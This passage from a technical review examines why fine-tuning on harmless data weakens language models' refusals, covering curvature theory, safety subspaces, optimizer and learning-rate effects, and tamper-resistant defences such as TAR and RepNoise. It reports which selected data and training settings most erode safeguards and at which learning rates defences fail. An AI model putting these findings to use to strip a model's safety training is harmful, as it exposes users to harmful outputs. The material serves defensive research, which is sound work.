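Training for twice as long then does 16 times the damage. If the gradient had a substantial component in the sensitive subspace from the start, the distance would grow with t and the damage with t², so doubling the time would only quadruple the damage.

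An example with two weights, x and y, shows how the path bends. Both start at zero. Safety depends only on y, with damage 50y², and the fine-tuning loss is −x + xy. At the start, the slope is −1 along x and 0 along y, so training increases x and does not change y. But the slope along y equals x, so training lowers y once x is positive. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2.

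| Time t | x | y | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.081 | 0.33 |

At t = 0.2, y has moved a tenth as far as x, but the movement in y causes all the damage. A check of the first gradient alone would have shown no movement in y.

In the example, a defender who removed the y component from every update would keep y at zero for the whole run. The example therefore doesn't support Springer and colleagues' conclusion that defences based on a fixed sensitive subspace must eventually fail. Such a defence fails only if the sensitive directions change during training.

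### A gap in the proof

*When Safety Routing Breaks* measured the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In one type of weight matrix in the final layer, it rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. In the middle layers, the eigenvalue for refusals fell. The rise could be a result of the model refusing less, since a refusal that has become less likely tends to have a larger gradient. Either way, a Fisher matrix computed before training soon goes out of date.

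This causes a problem for the fourth-power law. The error in the quadratic formula for damage can grow with the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows with t. The error can therefore be proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. In their proof, Springer and colleagues subtract this error and then keep the t⁴ term as if the error were smaller.

A small change to the example shows that the gap matters. Suppose the damage is 50(y + x²/2)² instead of 50y². The Fisher matrix at the starting point and the fine-tuning loss are both unchanged, so all three conditions still hold. Training still takes x to about t and y to about −t²/2, so the path bends as predicted. But the sensitive direction rotates as well, and the two terms inside the bracket nearly cancel. At t = 0.2, the damage is about 0.000002, ten thousand times less than in the original example.

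An appendix to the paper allows for rotation and adds a fourth requirement, that the coupling in condition 3 outweigh the rotation. The modified example fails this requirement. The main text nevertheless describes rotation as affecting only constant factors and calls the degradation "structurally inevitable".

A reworded abstract from June 2026 is more careful. In it, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Springer, write that curvature "can induce" drift into sensitive regions, and they present the three properties as sufficient conditions for degradation. But the conditions aren't sufficient as the February version defines them, because the modified example meets all three and suffers almost no damage of the predicted kind. A listing site gives the June abstract the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which describes a method of attacking models and probably belongs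 to another paper.

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most fine-tuning uses AdamW. Suppose the loss in the original example had an extra slope of 0.001 along y. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step of plain gradient descent would move x by 0.01 and y by only 0.00001. Adam's first step would move both by 0.01, because it divides each coordinate's gradient by its size, and the damage would be a million times greater. So under AdamW, a gradient that is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions can still produce a first step that moves far along them.

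### Seven datasets and an overlap score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They trained each model in two ways, with LoRA for three passes over the data and with full fine-tuning for one pass. Gemini-2.5-Flash then graded the responses to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

Three of the datasets were ordinary: 100 random examples from Alpaca, 100 random maths problems from GSM8K, and SamSum, a set of conversations with summaries. A fourth had 100 Alpaca examples that He, Xia and Henderson (2024) selected in *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, which used gradients to find harmless examples that break safety training. A fifth contained risky financial advice, and a sixth contained bad medical advice. The last had 100 openly harmful requests with compliant answers.

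| Training data | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| SamSum | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, random | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K, random | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
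| Openly harmful | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

The two Alpaca rows show how much the choice of harmless examples can matter. Both sets had 100 examples from the same source, but in full fine-tuning of LLaMA, the selected examples raised the score to 3.70 and the random ones to 1.76. The effect of a dataset also depends on the model. Maths problems hardly affected LLaMA, but with LoRA they made Qwen more harmful than the selected Alpaca examples did.

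Two of the fine-tuning runs in Springer and colleagues' table did no measurable damage. LLaMA scored 1.10 for harmfulness after LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K, compared with 1.11 before any fine-tuning, a difference too small to count as an improvement. These runs are exceptions to their claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, from which they conclude that degradation is unavoidable.

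To connect these results to the theory, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model:

overlap score = Δwᵀ F Δw

Here Δw is the weight change after the same random compression. Without the compression, the score would be twice the damage that the quadratic formula predicts. In full fine-tuning, the two kinds of bad advice scored about as high on overlap as the openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower.

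The exception was the selected Alpaca set, which the overlap score did not clearly separate from the ordinary data. This case matters most for the theory because bad medical advice is harmful in itself, which leaves the selected Alpaca examples as the only harmless data in the table chosen for their power to break safety. Springer and colleagues suggest noise from the compression as one reason. When compressed to 4,096 numbers, two perpendicular directions typically appear to have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 instead of zero, so small overlaps are hard to detect.

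The overlap score was not clearly related to harmfulness in the LoRA runs either. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, or that the path's bending matters more when training can change the weights only in restricted ways. Both explanations are possible, but the experiments did not test them.

Even where the score works, it doesn't test the fourth-power law. Calculating it requires the finished weight change, so it can indicate damage before a safety test but not before training. A large score also doesn't show whether the weights entered the sensitive subspace on the first step or curved into it later. The score depends on the direction of the weight change, but it also increases with the change's length. Springer and colleagues did not plot damage against training time or estimate γ for any model.

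They say the necessary calculation takes too much compute. That would be true of computing the whole Hessian, but condition 3 needs only the product Hg. One can approximate Hg by taking a tiny step along g, computing the gradient again and dividing the change in the gradient by the step size. This requires one extra gradient computation, though low-precision arithmetic could make the result noisy.

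*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* describes a related measurement on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data, then trained it again on pretraining text and split each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term. The curvature term mattered more when the fine-tuning data contained less pretraining text. This supports the idea that curvature affects how quickly a model loses what fine-tuning taught it. However, the measurement concerns the curvature of the loss that gets worse, while condition 3 is about the loss that training is reducing.

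### Where harmless gradients point at the start

Condition 2 may be false for common training data. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the direction that reduced the Alpaca loss with the direction that made harmful answers more likely and safe ones less likely. The cosine similarity was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training, whereas it would be near zero for unrelated directions. One likely reason is that both Alpaca's answers and harmful answers do what the user asks instead of refusing.

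If this overlap is present at the first step, harmless training can damage safety without the path bending. Wu and colleagues did not measure overlap with the Fisher subspace, so their result doesn't directly test condition 2, but it makes this simpler explanation more plausible.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked how models' weights changed during training. The researchers fine-tuned aligned models on unsafe answers and called the resulting weight change a "danger direction". They got a safety direction by training the same models further on preferences for safe answers. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset and recorded how far its weights moved along each direction.

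The weights drifted steadily along the danger directions and hardly moved along the safety direction. In the first phase, the drift grew from 0 to 6 units while a safety score fell from about 5 to 4. In the second, the drift slowed and the score dropped below 1. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B also drifted towards danger, on both Dolly and Alpaca, although the decline in safety didn't always have two clear phases.

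The late collapse is consistent with damage that grows faster than distance, or with the edge of a safety basin. But the drift does not look like the bending path in the theory. Under conditions 2 and 3, movement into the sensitive subspace should start slowly and speed up, but the drift towards danger was fastest at the beginning. This is only indirect evidence against a second-order cause, because a danger direction is not a Fisher eigenvector and these runs used LoRA and AdamW.

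The danger and safety directions also came from different training methods, which confounds the comparison between them. The harmless runs and the danger directions both came from supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate written answers, while the safety direction came from preference training, so some of the shared drift could reflect the training method. A direction from supervised training on safe answers to the same requests would have been a better control. The length of the drift is also a poor guide by itself. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that similar displacements can have very different effects on a model's general abilities.

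Experiments that select the training data give stronger evidence that direction matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* gives each harmless example a risk score, based on how much further one gradient step on it goes towards danger than towards safety. The researchers ranked the Dolly examples by this score, divided them into five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. The attack success rate was 71.3% for the model trained on the riskiest group, and 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.5% for the others, in descending order of risk.

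*When Safety Routing Breaks* seems to contradict this. It found that harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety did about as much damage as random examples or those that conflicted most. This suggests that the initial gradient predicts damage poorly, which would support Springer and colleagues. But the scoring method makes a large difference. When the risk score left out a correction for the size of each update, it favoured short answers, and the attack success rate for the group ranked riskiest fell from 71.3% to 13.1%, below that of the three middle groups. Two earlier gradient-based scores also failed to rank the groups correctly on Qwen.

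The risk score also depends on the weights at which the gradient is computed. It worked best where safety was already changing quickly. At less sensitive weights, the riskiest group reached only 38.4%. This supports Springer and colleagues' point that the important directions depend on the model's current weights. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the damage to Llama-3.1-8B, from 79.6% down to 28.0%, although the two models have different parameter spaces. So some of the risk must come from the examples themselves, regardless of a particular model's geometry.

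A theorem in *finetuning spillover* offers an explanation that doesn't involve bending. It covers training in which the weights move so little that each example's gradient stays almost constant. If the gradients for the training examples overlap with those for some other behaviour, fine-tuning must change that behaviour too, by an amount that grows with the square of the overlap. One could compare this explanation with the fourth-power law by measuring how far the weights move into the sensitive subspace over the first few steps of plain gradient descent. The distance should grow in proportion to time if overlap is the cause, and with the square of time if bending is.

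### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Many defences assume that we can find the directions in weight space responsible for safety and stop fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each weight matrix had changed most. They did the same for base models they had trained only on safe responses.

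Next they fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the leading directions. These directions did not contain a larger share of the harmful updates than of the useful ones, or a larger share of either than random directions did. Keeping the leading directions affected behaviour somewhat more than keeping random ones, but it increased both maths accuracy and harmfulness. The aligned Llama-3.2-1B had a harmfulness score of 2.80, which the full harmful update raised to 4.07. Keeping three quarters of the directions gave a score of 3.66 with the leading ones and 3.56 with random ones.

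Ponkshe and colleagues then tried to remove the harm from a mixed update. They trained on data that was one-fifth harmful and four-fifths maths, and deleted the part of the update in the leading directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Deleting random directions instead reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and lowered accuracy less. When they compared the useful, harmful and safety updates in pairs, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

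Ponkshe and colleagues appear to disagree with Springer and colleagues, but the two groups measure different things. Springer and colleagues look for the directions in which a small change to the weights alters safe responses most. Ponkshe and colleagues look for the directions in which training moved the weights farthest, and these may have little effect on safety. The subspaces Ponkshe and colleagues use are also much larger. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, keeping 1% of the directions leaves about 164,000 independent ways to change the weights, compared with at most 100 in a Fisher matrix built from 100 gradients.

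The two groups also ask different questions about the directions they find. Springer and colleagues' theorem requires safety to depend on few directions, but maths or general knowledge can depend on the same ones. Ponkshe and colleagues ask whether any directions affect only safety. Both groups could be right if a small set of directions strongly affects many abilities, including refusal.

But that would make condition 2 harder to satisfy. If useful skills depend on the same directions as refusals, the gradient for a useful task will usually have a component in those directions from the first step. Harmless training would then damage safety through this overlap, and the bending of the path would at most add to the damage. Blocking the shared directions would also block some of the learning the fine-tuning was meant to produce, as Ponkshe and colleagues found when they removed those directions.

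## Learning rate, batch size and optimizer in ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the same harmless dataset can weaken a model's refusals a lot or very little, depending on training settings that many users leave at their defaults. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) kept the data fixed and varied those settings, which cut the attack success rate from 16% to about 5% for one model and dataset.

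### Gentler settings and fewer unsafe answers

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of 14,400 instructions with answers. The default settings were AdamW, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 8 examples on each of two processors. They then gave the model 520 AdvBench requests and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no refusal phrase.

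Lower learning rates and larger batches each reduced the number of unsafe answers after fine-tuning. Gradient accumulation did too. It adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it has nearly the same effect as a larger batch. With the best settings, the model gave 24 unsafe answers instead of 83.

| Model and training data | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
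|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, obedience examples | 45.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

The obedience data consists of ten examples that train the model to follow any instruction, none of them a harmful request.

The gains were smaller on harder tests. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around refusals, the best settings lowered Llama-2's attack success rate only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model also answered fewer harmless prompts written in the same style, 75% instead of 80%, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more prompts of any kind. The dataset matters as well as the settings, because training on 15,000 examples from another instruction dataset, ORCA, produced no unsafe answers.

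Kim and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between repeated runs, and this variation can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run five times with only the random seed changed. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of 440 unsafe requests after one run and 82% after another. That nine-point gap is close to the 11-point improvement that Kim and colleagues found for Llama-2 on Dolly. Their improvements of 50 points for Qwen and 31 for Phi are unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 4.6% and 2.7% is only ten answers, so it could be.

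A more serious problem is that it's hard to tell whether the safer models learned the task. Kim and colleagues measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a general test of following instructions. Llama-2 scored 4.46 out of 10 with the default settings and 4.89 with the best ones. But in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the same chat model scored 5.40 before any fine-tuning and 3.36 after training on Dolly. A setting that hardly changed the model would therefore do well on both safety and usefulness. For Llama-3.2-1B, Kim and colleagues tried learning rates as low as 2 × 10⁻⁸, a thousandth of the default.

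It is fairer to compare runs that have learned the training data equally well, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* does for models trained on narrow, harmful data. Of 29 learning-rate schedules, tried on one model and one kind of data, none gave better-aligned behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. In that case, gentler schedules protected the model only by reducing how much it learned. Harmless data may be different, since a model can learn to answer the questions in Dolly without learning anything unsafe, but MT-Bench scores can't show that it is.

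### What averaging the weights does

Kim and colleagues' second method gave the lowest attack success rates in the table. It keeps an exponential moving average of the weights. AdamW trains one copy of the model, θ, as usual, and after each step t the method updates a second copy:

averaged weights at step t = β × (averaged weights at step t − 1) + (1 − β) × θₜ

The average starts at the aligned model. A larger β gives past weights more influence, so the second copy changes more slowly than the first.

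Their settings list β as 0.1, but their table of variants gives the 2.7% result for β = 0.25. With either value, the aligned weights drop out of the average almost at once. At β = 0.25, their share is 0.25 after one step, 0.06 after two and about one in a million after ten. The average lags the trained copy by a third of a step, so the two should behave almost identically. It is hard to see how so little smoothing could remove five-sixths of the unsafe answers.

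A different rule would fit the results better. Suppose training mixed a share β of the original aligned weights back in after every step. If each step moves the weights a length s in the same direction, their distance from the original weights levels off at s(1 − β)/β, or 3s for β = 0.25, however long training lasts. Mixing the original weights in only every ten steps would let the model drift ten times as far.

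Kim and colleagues found an attack success rate of 2.7% when they averaged at every step, 12.1% at every fifth and 12.7% at every tenth, whereas the printed formula predicts almost no effect from averaging at any frequency. They also describe the method as applying the average to the original model's parameters, which sounds more like the second rule. The match is only rough, but if the code did pull the model back towards its starting point, the method worked by limiting how far the model moved, which fits the proximity explanation.

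In the same paper, however, an L2 penalty, which also discourages the weights from moving far, lowered the attack success rate on Dolly only from 16.0% to 14.4% and made no difference on Alpaca. Kim and colleagues don't report how strong the penalty was or how far the weights moved under it, so it may have been too weak.

### Larger steps also cover more distance

The learning rate also affects how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ makes each AdamW step about two and a half times as long. Batch size changes the number of steps. One pass over Dolly takes 900 updates with batches of 16 but 56 with batches of 256, and five passes with the larger batches take about 280. Larger batches have less noisy gradients, so their steps cancel out less, but the weights probably still end closer to where they started.

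The settings that preserved refusals therefore probably also moved the weights less. Under the proximity explanation, runs with those settings stopped before they reached unsafe weights, while under the reachability explanation, the large, noisy steps in the other runs led along a more damaging path. Distinguishing between the two requires measuring how far the weights moved and comparing runs in which they moved the same distance.

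Kim and colleagues plotted attack success rate against the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights, and the two rose together. But they didn't match the runs for task performance or isolate runs that had moved equally far with different settings. The distances in the plot go up to about 6, whereas random noise removed Llama-2's refusals only at a standard deviation of about 0.004 per weight, which moves the weights by roughly 330. As in the basin experiments, distance can predict damage only among changes that point in similar directions.

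Training for longer sometimes made the model safer, even though it should also move the weights further from the aligned model. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high however many passes Kim and colleagues made over the data. At a lower learning rate, the attack success rate fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with more passes. If the weights kept moving away from the aligned model during those passes, distance can't be what caused the earlier damage.

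Guan and colleagues varied the settings on data that weakens safety training much more. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples, selected because they were outliers in their dataset. Training on the selected Dolly examples gave a harmfulness score of 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 for 100 random ones. The score rose with the learning rate, then levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Higher learning rates take longer steps, so the weights presumably kept moving farther from their starting point while the harm stopped increasing. This is weak evidence against proximity, because the score may have levelled off only because the model had already lost most of its refusals.

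Their batch-size results are harder to explain by distance. Harm was greatest with batches of 10 to 20 examples, or five to ten updates per pass. Smaller batches did less harm despite giving more updates. Their noisier steps may have cancelled each other out, so drawing a conclusion would require measuring how far the weights moved.

In another experiment, Guan and colleagues trained the model they had already damaged on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Higher learning rates reduced its harmfulness more sharply, reversing some of the damage. Whether a large learning rate makes a model less safe therefore depends on where training starts and which way the data pushes the weights.

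The data also matters when the settings stay the same. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on them with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as before. This did far less harm than training on the datasets' original answers, and one pass over the self-written Dolly answers even made the model slightly safer. They attribute the damage to how new the content is to the model rather than to the mechanics of fine-tuning.

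### How SGD, AdamW and Muon shape an update

Changing the optimizer is a better way to separate direction from distance, because two optimizers can take steps of the same length that change a weight matrix in very different ways. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Suppose the gradient for a matrix of four weights has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its singular values are 4 and 2. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the three optimizers turn this gradient into the following updates, which they subtract from the weights:

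| Optimizer | Rows of the update | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 and 2 |
| AdamW, first step | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

SGD keeps the gradient's proportions. AdamW gives all four weights an equal step, which in this example puts the whole change into one of the gradient's two directions. Muon keeps both directions but makes them equally strong.

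Muon keeps a running total of past gradients and makes its singular values roughly equal before each step. If the total is UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, using a few matrix multiplications instead of an exact decomposition. A common version then multiplies the result by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side, so that at the same learning rate the typical change per weight is about the same as AdamW's. Muon's steps are then similar in length to AdamW's but spread more evenly across singular directions.

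Kim and colleagues also found that gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, lowered Llama-2's attack success rate from 16.0% to 9.6%. Clipping directly shortens the steps SGD takes, but shrinking all gradients by the same factor barely changes AdamW's steps, because AdamW rescales gradients anyway. Under AdamW, clipping therefore works mainly by limiting the influence of batches with unusually large gradients. Guan and colleagues' outlier examples had large gradients for their length, so a few such examples in an ordinary dataset could account for some of the damage.

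### Forgetting under different optimizers

Most comparisons of these optimizers measure how much general knowledge a model loses in fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned them on maths, instructions or code at many learning rates. For a given level of performance on the new task, models forgot least when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

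*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also compares optimizers at equal fine-tuning loss. In models pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with Muon-based methods caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in a small GPT-2 model and 2.1 times as much in Pythia-70M. The optimizer can change how much a model forgets even when it learns the new task equally well. But models with equal loss can differ in how far their weights moved, and Muon may have moved them farther.

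Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, measured both forgetting and distance from the original weights. Full fine-tuning on maths lowered Llama-2-7B's average commonsense reasoning score from 63.5 to 56.8 with Adam and 55.4 with Muon. On maths and code, Muon's cosine distance from the original weights was 5.6 to 7.4 times Adam's. For small changes, cosine distance grows roughly with the square of displacement, so Muon moved the weights about 2.4 to 2.7 times as far. These results fit the idea that greater distance causes more forgetting.

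Their LoRA runs don't fit an explanation based on distance. In those runs, Muon's cosine distance was only 0.2 to 0.8 times Adam's, but its commonsense score was lower, at 56.9 against 57.7. The difference is small, but if distance explained the scores, Muon's would be higher.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that weights can move further without more forgetting, in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. They trained four models on maths problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely, using the best learning rate for each optimizer. AdamW and Muon reached similar maths scores, but Muon moved the weight matrices 1.7 to 3.7 times as far. Differences in forgetting were mostly within the variation between runs. In Qwen3-4B, for example, Muon moved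 the average matrix by 0.218 and AdamW by 0.074, while the average score on six unrelated tests rose by 0.35 points with Muon and 0.37 with AdamW.

The two optimizers also distributed the change differently. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions that share a change. It equals the squared length of the change divided by its squared largest singular value. For Qwen3-4B, it was 656 with Muon and 19 with AdamW. Muon's total change was about three times as long as AdamW's, but its largest singular value was about half as large. Researchers testing proximity therefore have to specify which of these two measures of distance they are using.

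All of these runs showed little forgetting, so they are a weak test of what causes it. When Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead, a 1.2-billion-weight model pretrained with AdamW forgot more when fine-tuned with Muon. Its loss on pretraining text rose by 0.73 with Muon and 0.49 with AdamW at the same learning rate. For a model pretrained with Muon, the increases were 0.38 and 0.36. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that models pretrained with Muon do better after fine-tuning when pretraining data is limited, but that models pretrained with AdamW do better when there is enough data. Results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

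These figures all measure lost knowledge. They don't show which optimizer best preserves refusals, because a model can forget facts and still refuse, or stop refusing without forgetting facts.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* (2025) proposes that forgetting depends on how much the model's outputs change, rather than how far its weights move. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed about as well on new tasks as models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and they forgot less. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning could match reinforcement learning when its example answers came from a suitable distribution, so the advantage did not depend on the training algorithm.

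This would explain why Muon could move the weights farther without causing more forgetting. Zhao and colleagues found that, at the same learning rate, AdamW changed the model's outputs more than Muon did. In all four models, the optimizer with the lower KL divergence at its best learning rate also had the better average score on the six unrelated tests.

The relationship is less reliable in other studies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounted for only about 27% of the variation. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on a set of biomedical questions, with only six runs for each model and task.

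KL divergence on the new task could also miss a loss of refusals. A model's answers to maths problems may hardly change while its answers to harmful requests change completely. To apply this idea to safety, researchers would also need to measure the divergence on harmful requests, where a change in the first few words can turn a refusal into compliance.

### Equal distance and equal learning

A direct test would fine-tune one aligned model on the same harmless data with SGD, AdamW and Muon, running each optimizer at several learning rates and saving the model at many points. For each saved model, researchers would record how far the weights had moved from the aligned model, the loss on unseen examples of the task and the attack success rate. They would then compare attack success rates across optimizers, using saved models matched on distance and loss.

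If the matched models refused at clearly different rates, that would count against the proximity explanation. The objection about rescaling a network doesn't apply, since all the runs start from the same weights. Matching the task loss matters as much as matching the distance, because otherwise an optimizer could look safe only because the model had learned less.

Each setting would need several random seeds, because Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between identical runs. The experiment should also include models pretrained with Muon, to separate the effect of an optimizer from the effect of switching to it. It should match models by largest singular value as well as by total displacement, since the two measures can rank two models in opposite orders.

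Equal refusal rates would not prove the proximity explanation, because the data might push all three optimizers in the same harmful direction. A second test could compare models with the same task loss but very different displacements, like those in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. If a model that had moved three times as far refused just as often, distance could not determine how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning.

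## Safeguards that hold at one learning rate and fail at another

Developers who publish a model's weights can't control how others fine-tune it, so some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive harmful fine-tuning. They usually measure success by the number of training steps a safeguard withstands. Rosati and colleagues tested nine models with such safeguards at five learning rates. Some withstood more than 500 steps at one rate but only a few dozen at another.

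### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as one trained to lose its knowledge of dangerous biology. In each round, TAR copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard survived. It then changes the original model to reduce

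λ₁ × L_safeguard(weights after the attack) + λ₂ × L_retain(original weights)

The first term of TAR's loss is high when the attack succeeds, and the second is high when the original model gets worse at ordinary text or its internal activations drift from their earlier values. Differentiating through all 64 steps would take a great deal of computation, so TAR computes the first term's gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it directly to the original model.

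The choice of safeguard loss mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it jump in the first few steps, but the attack then quickly recovered. They had more success rewarding high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually blocked the simulated attack from start to finish.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without a defence and 28.1% with TAR. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with other defences averaged 61% to 66%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR improved refusals less. After fine-tuning, the average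 attack success rate was 63.9% for the TAR model and 72.5% for the ordinary model. They warned that protection was uneven against LoRA-style attacks and against some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered.

### RepNoise: scrambling harmful representations

RepNoise, from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, changes how a model represents harmful text internally. Its training loss has three parts:

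loss = L_harmless + α × L_noise − β × L_harmful

The first part preserves performance on harmless text. The middle part pushes the activations that harmful text produces in each layer towards random noise, so that later training has less to build on. The last part has a minus sign, so it makes harmful answers less likely. Changing the early layers was essential, since the defence gave no protection when the researchers froze the first ten layers during defence training.

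The RepNoise researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, with and without their defence, on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier gave the undefended model's answers harmfulness scores of 0.47 to 0.74 and the RepNoise model's answers 0.08 to 0.13. RepNoise hardly changed the model's general abilities. A simpler defence without the noise term was much less effective at higher learning rates. With 1,000 examples, its harmfulness score was 0.26 at the lowest rate, 0.64 at the middle one and 0.77 at the highest.

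The paper's theory treats the probability of arriving at harmful weights as the product of one factor for "static distance" and another for "reachability". Its static distance is a difference in loss, not a distance between weights. As printed, the static-distance factor is exp(starting loss − final loss), so raising the starting loss on harmful text would increase it, although the paper presents this as a way to reduce both factors. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues acknowledged that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, as could harmful questions from a different dataset.

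### The same weights at five learning rates

In 2026, Rosati and colleagues compared earlier defences with their own method, SpecDef, using published versions of the defended models. They fine-tuned each model on 1,020 WMDP-bio questions with AdamW, in batches of six, for up to 510 steps. A run ended early if the model scored above 60% on 255 other questions, or if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. The table gives the average number of steps taken to reach 60% over three random seeds.

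| Learning rate | Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 93 | Not reached in 510 (46.8%) | Not reached in 510 (30.7%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 33 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, seven of the nine defended models averaged below 60% after all 510 steps. At 8 × 10⁻⁶ and above, all nine passed 60%, though TAR took about three times as many steps as the undefended model at 10⁻⁵. A separate model pretrained on filtered text stayed below 60% at 10⁻⁵.

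Every run in a column of this table starts from the same weights, so the distance to the nearest weights that score 60% is the same at every learning rate. The number of steps a defence withstands therefore can't measure that distance. Someone who tested TAR only at 10⁻⁶ would have concluded that fine-tuning barely affected it.

Part of the gain needed to reach the 60% threshold probably comes from practice with the test's format rather than recovered knowledge, since even the undefended model started at 48.2% and passed 60% after 20 steps at 10⁻⁵. This makes it harder to say how much knowledge each defence removed, but it doesn't affect the comparison between learning rates.

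### How far each run could move

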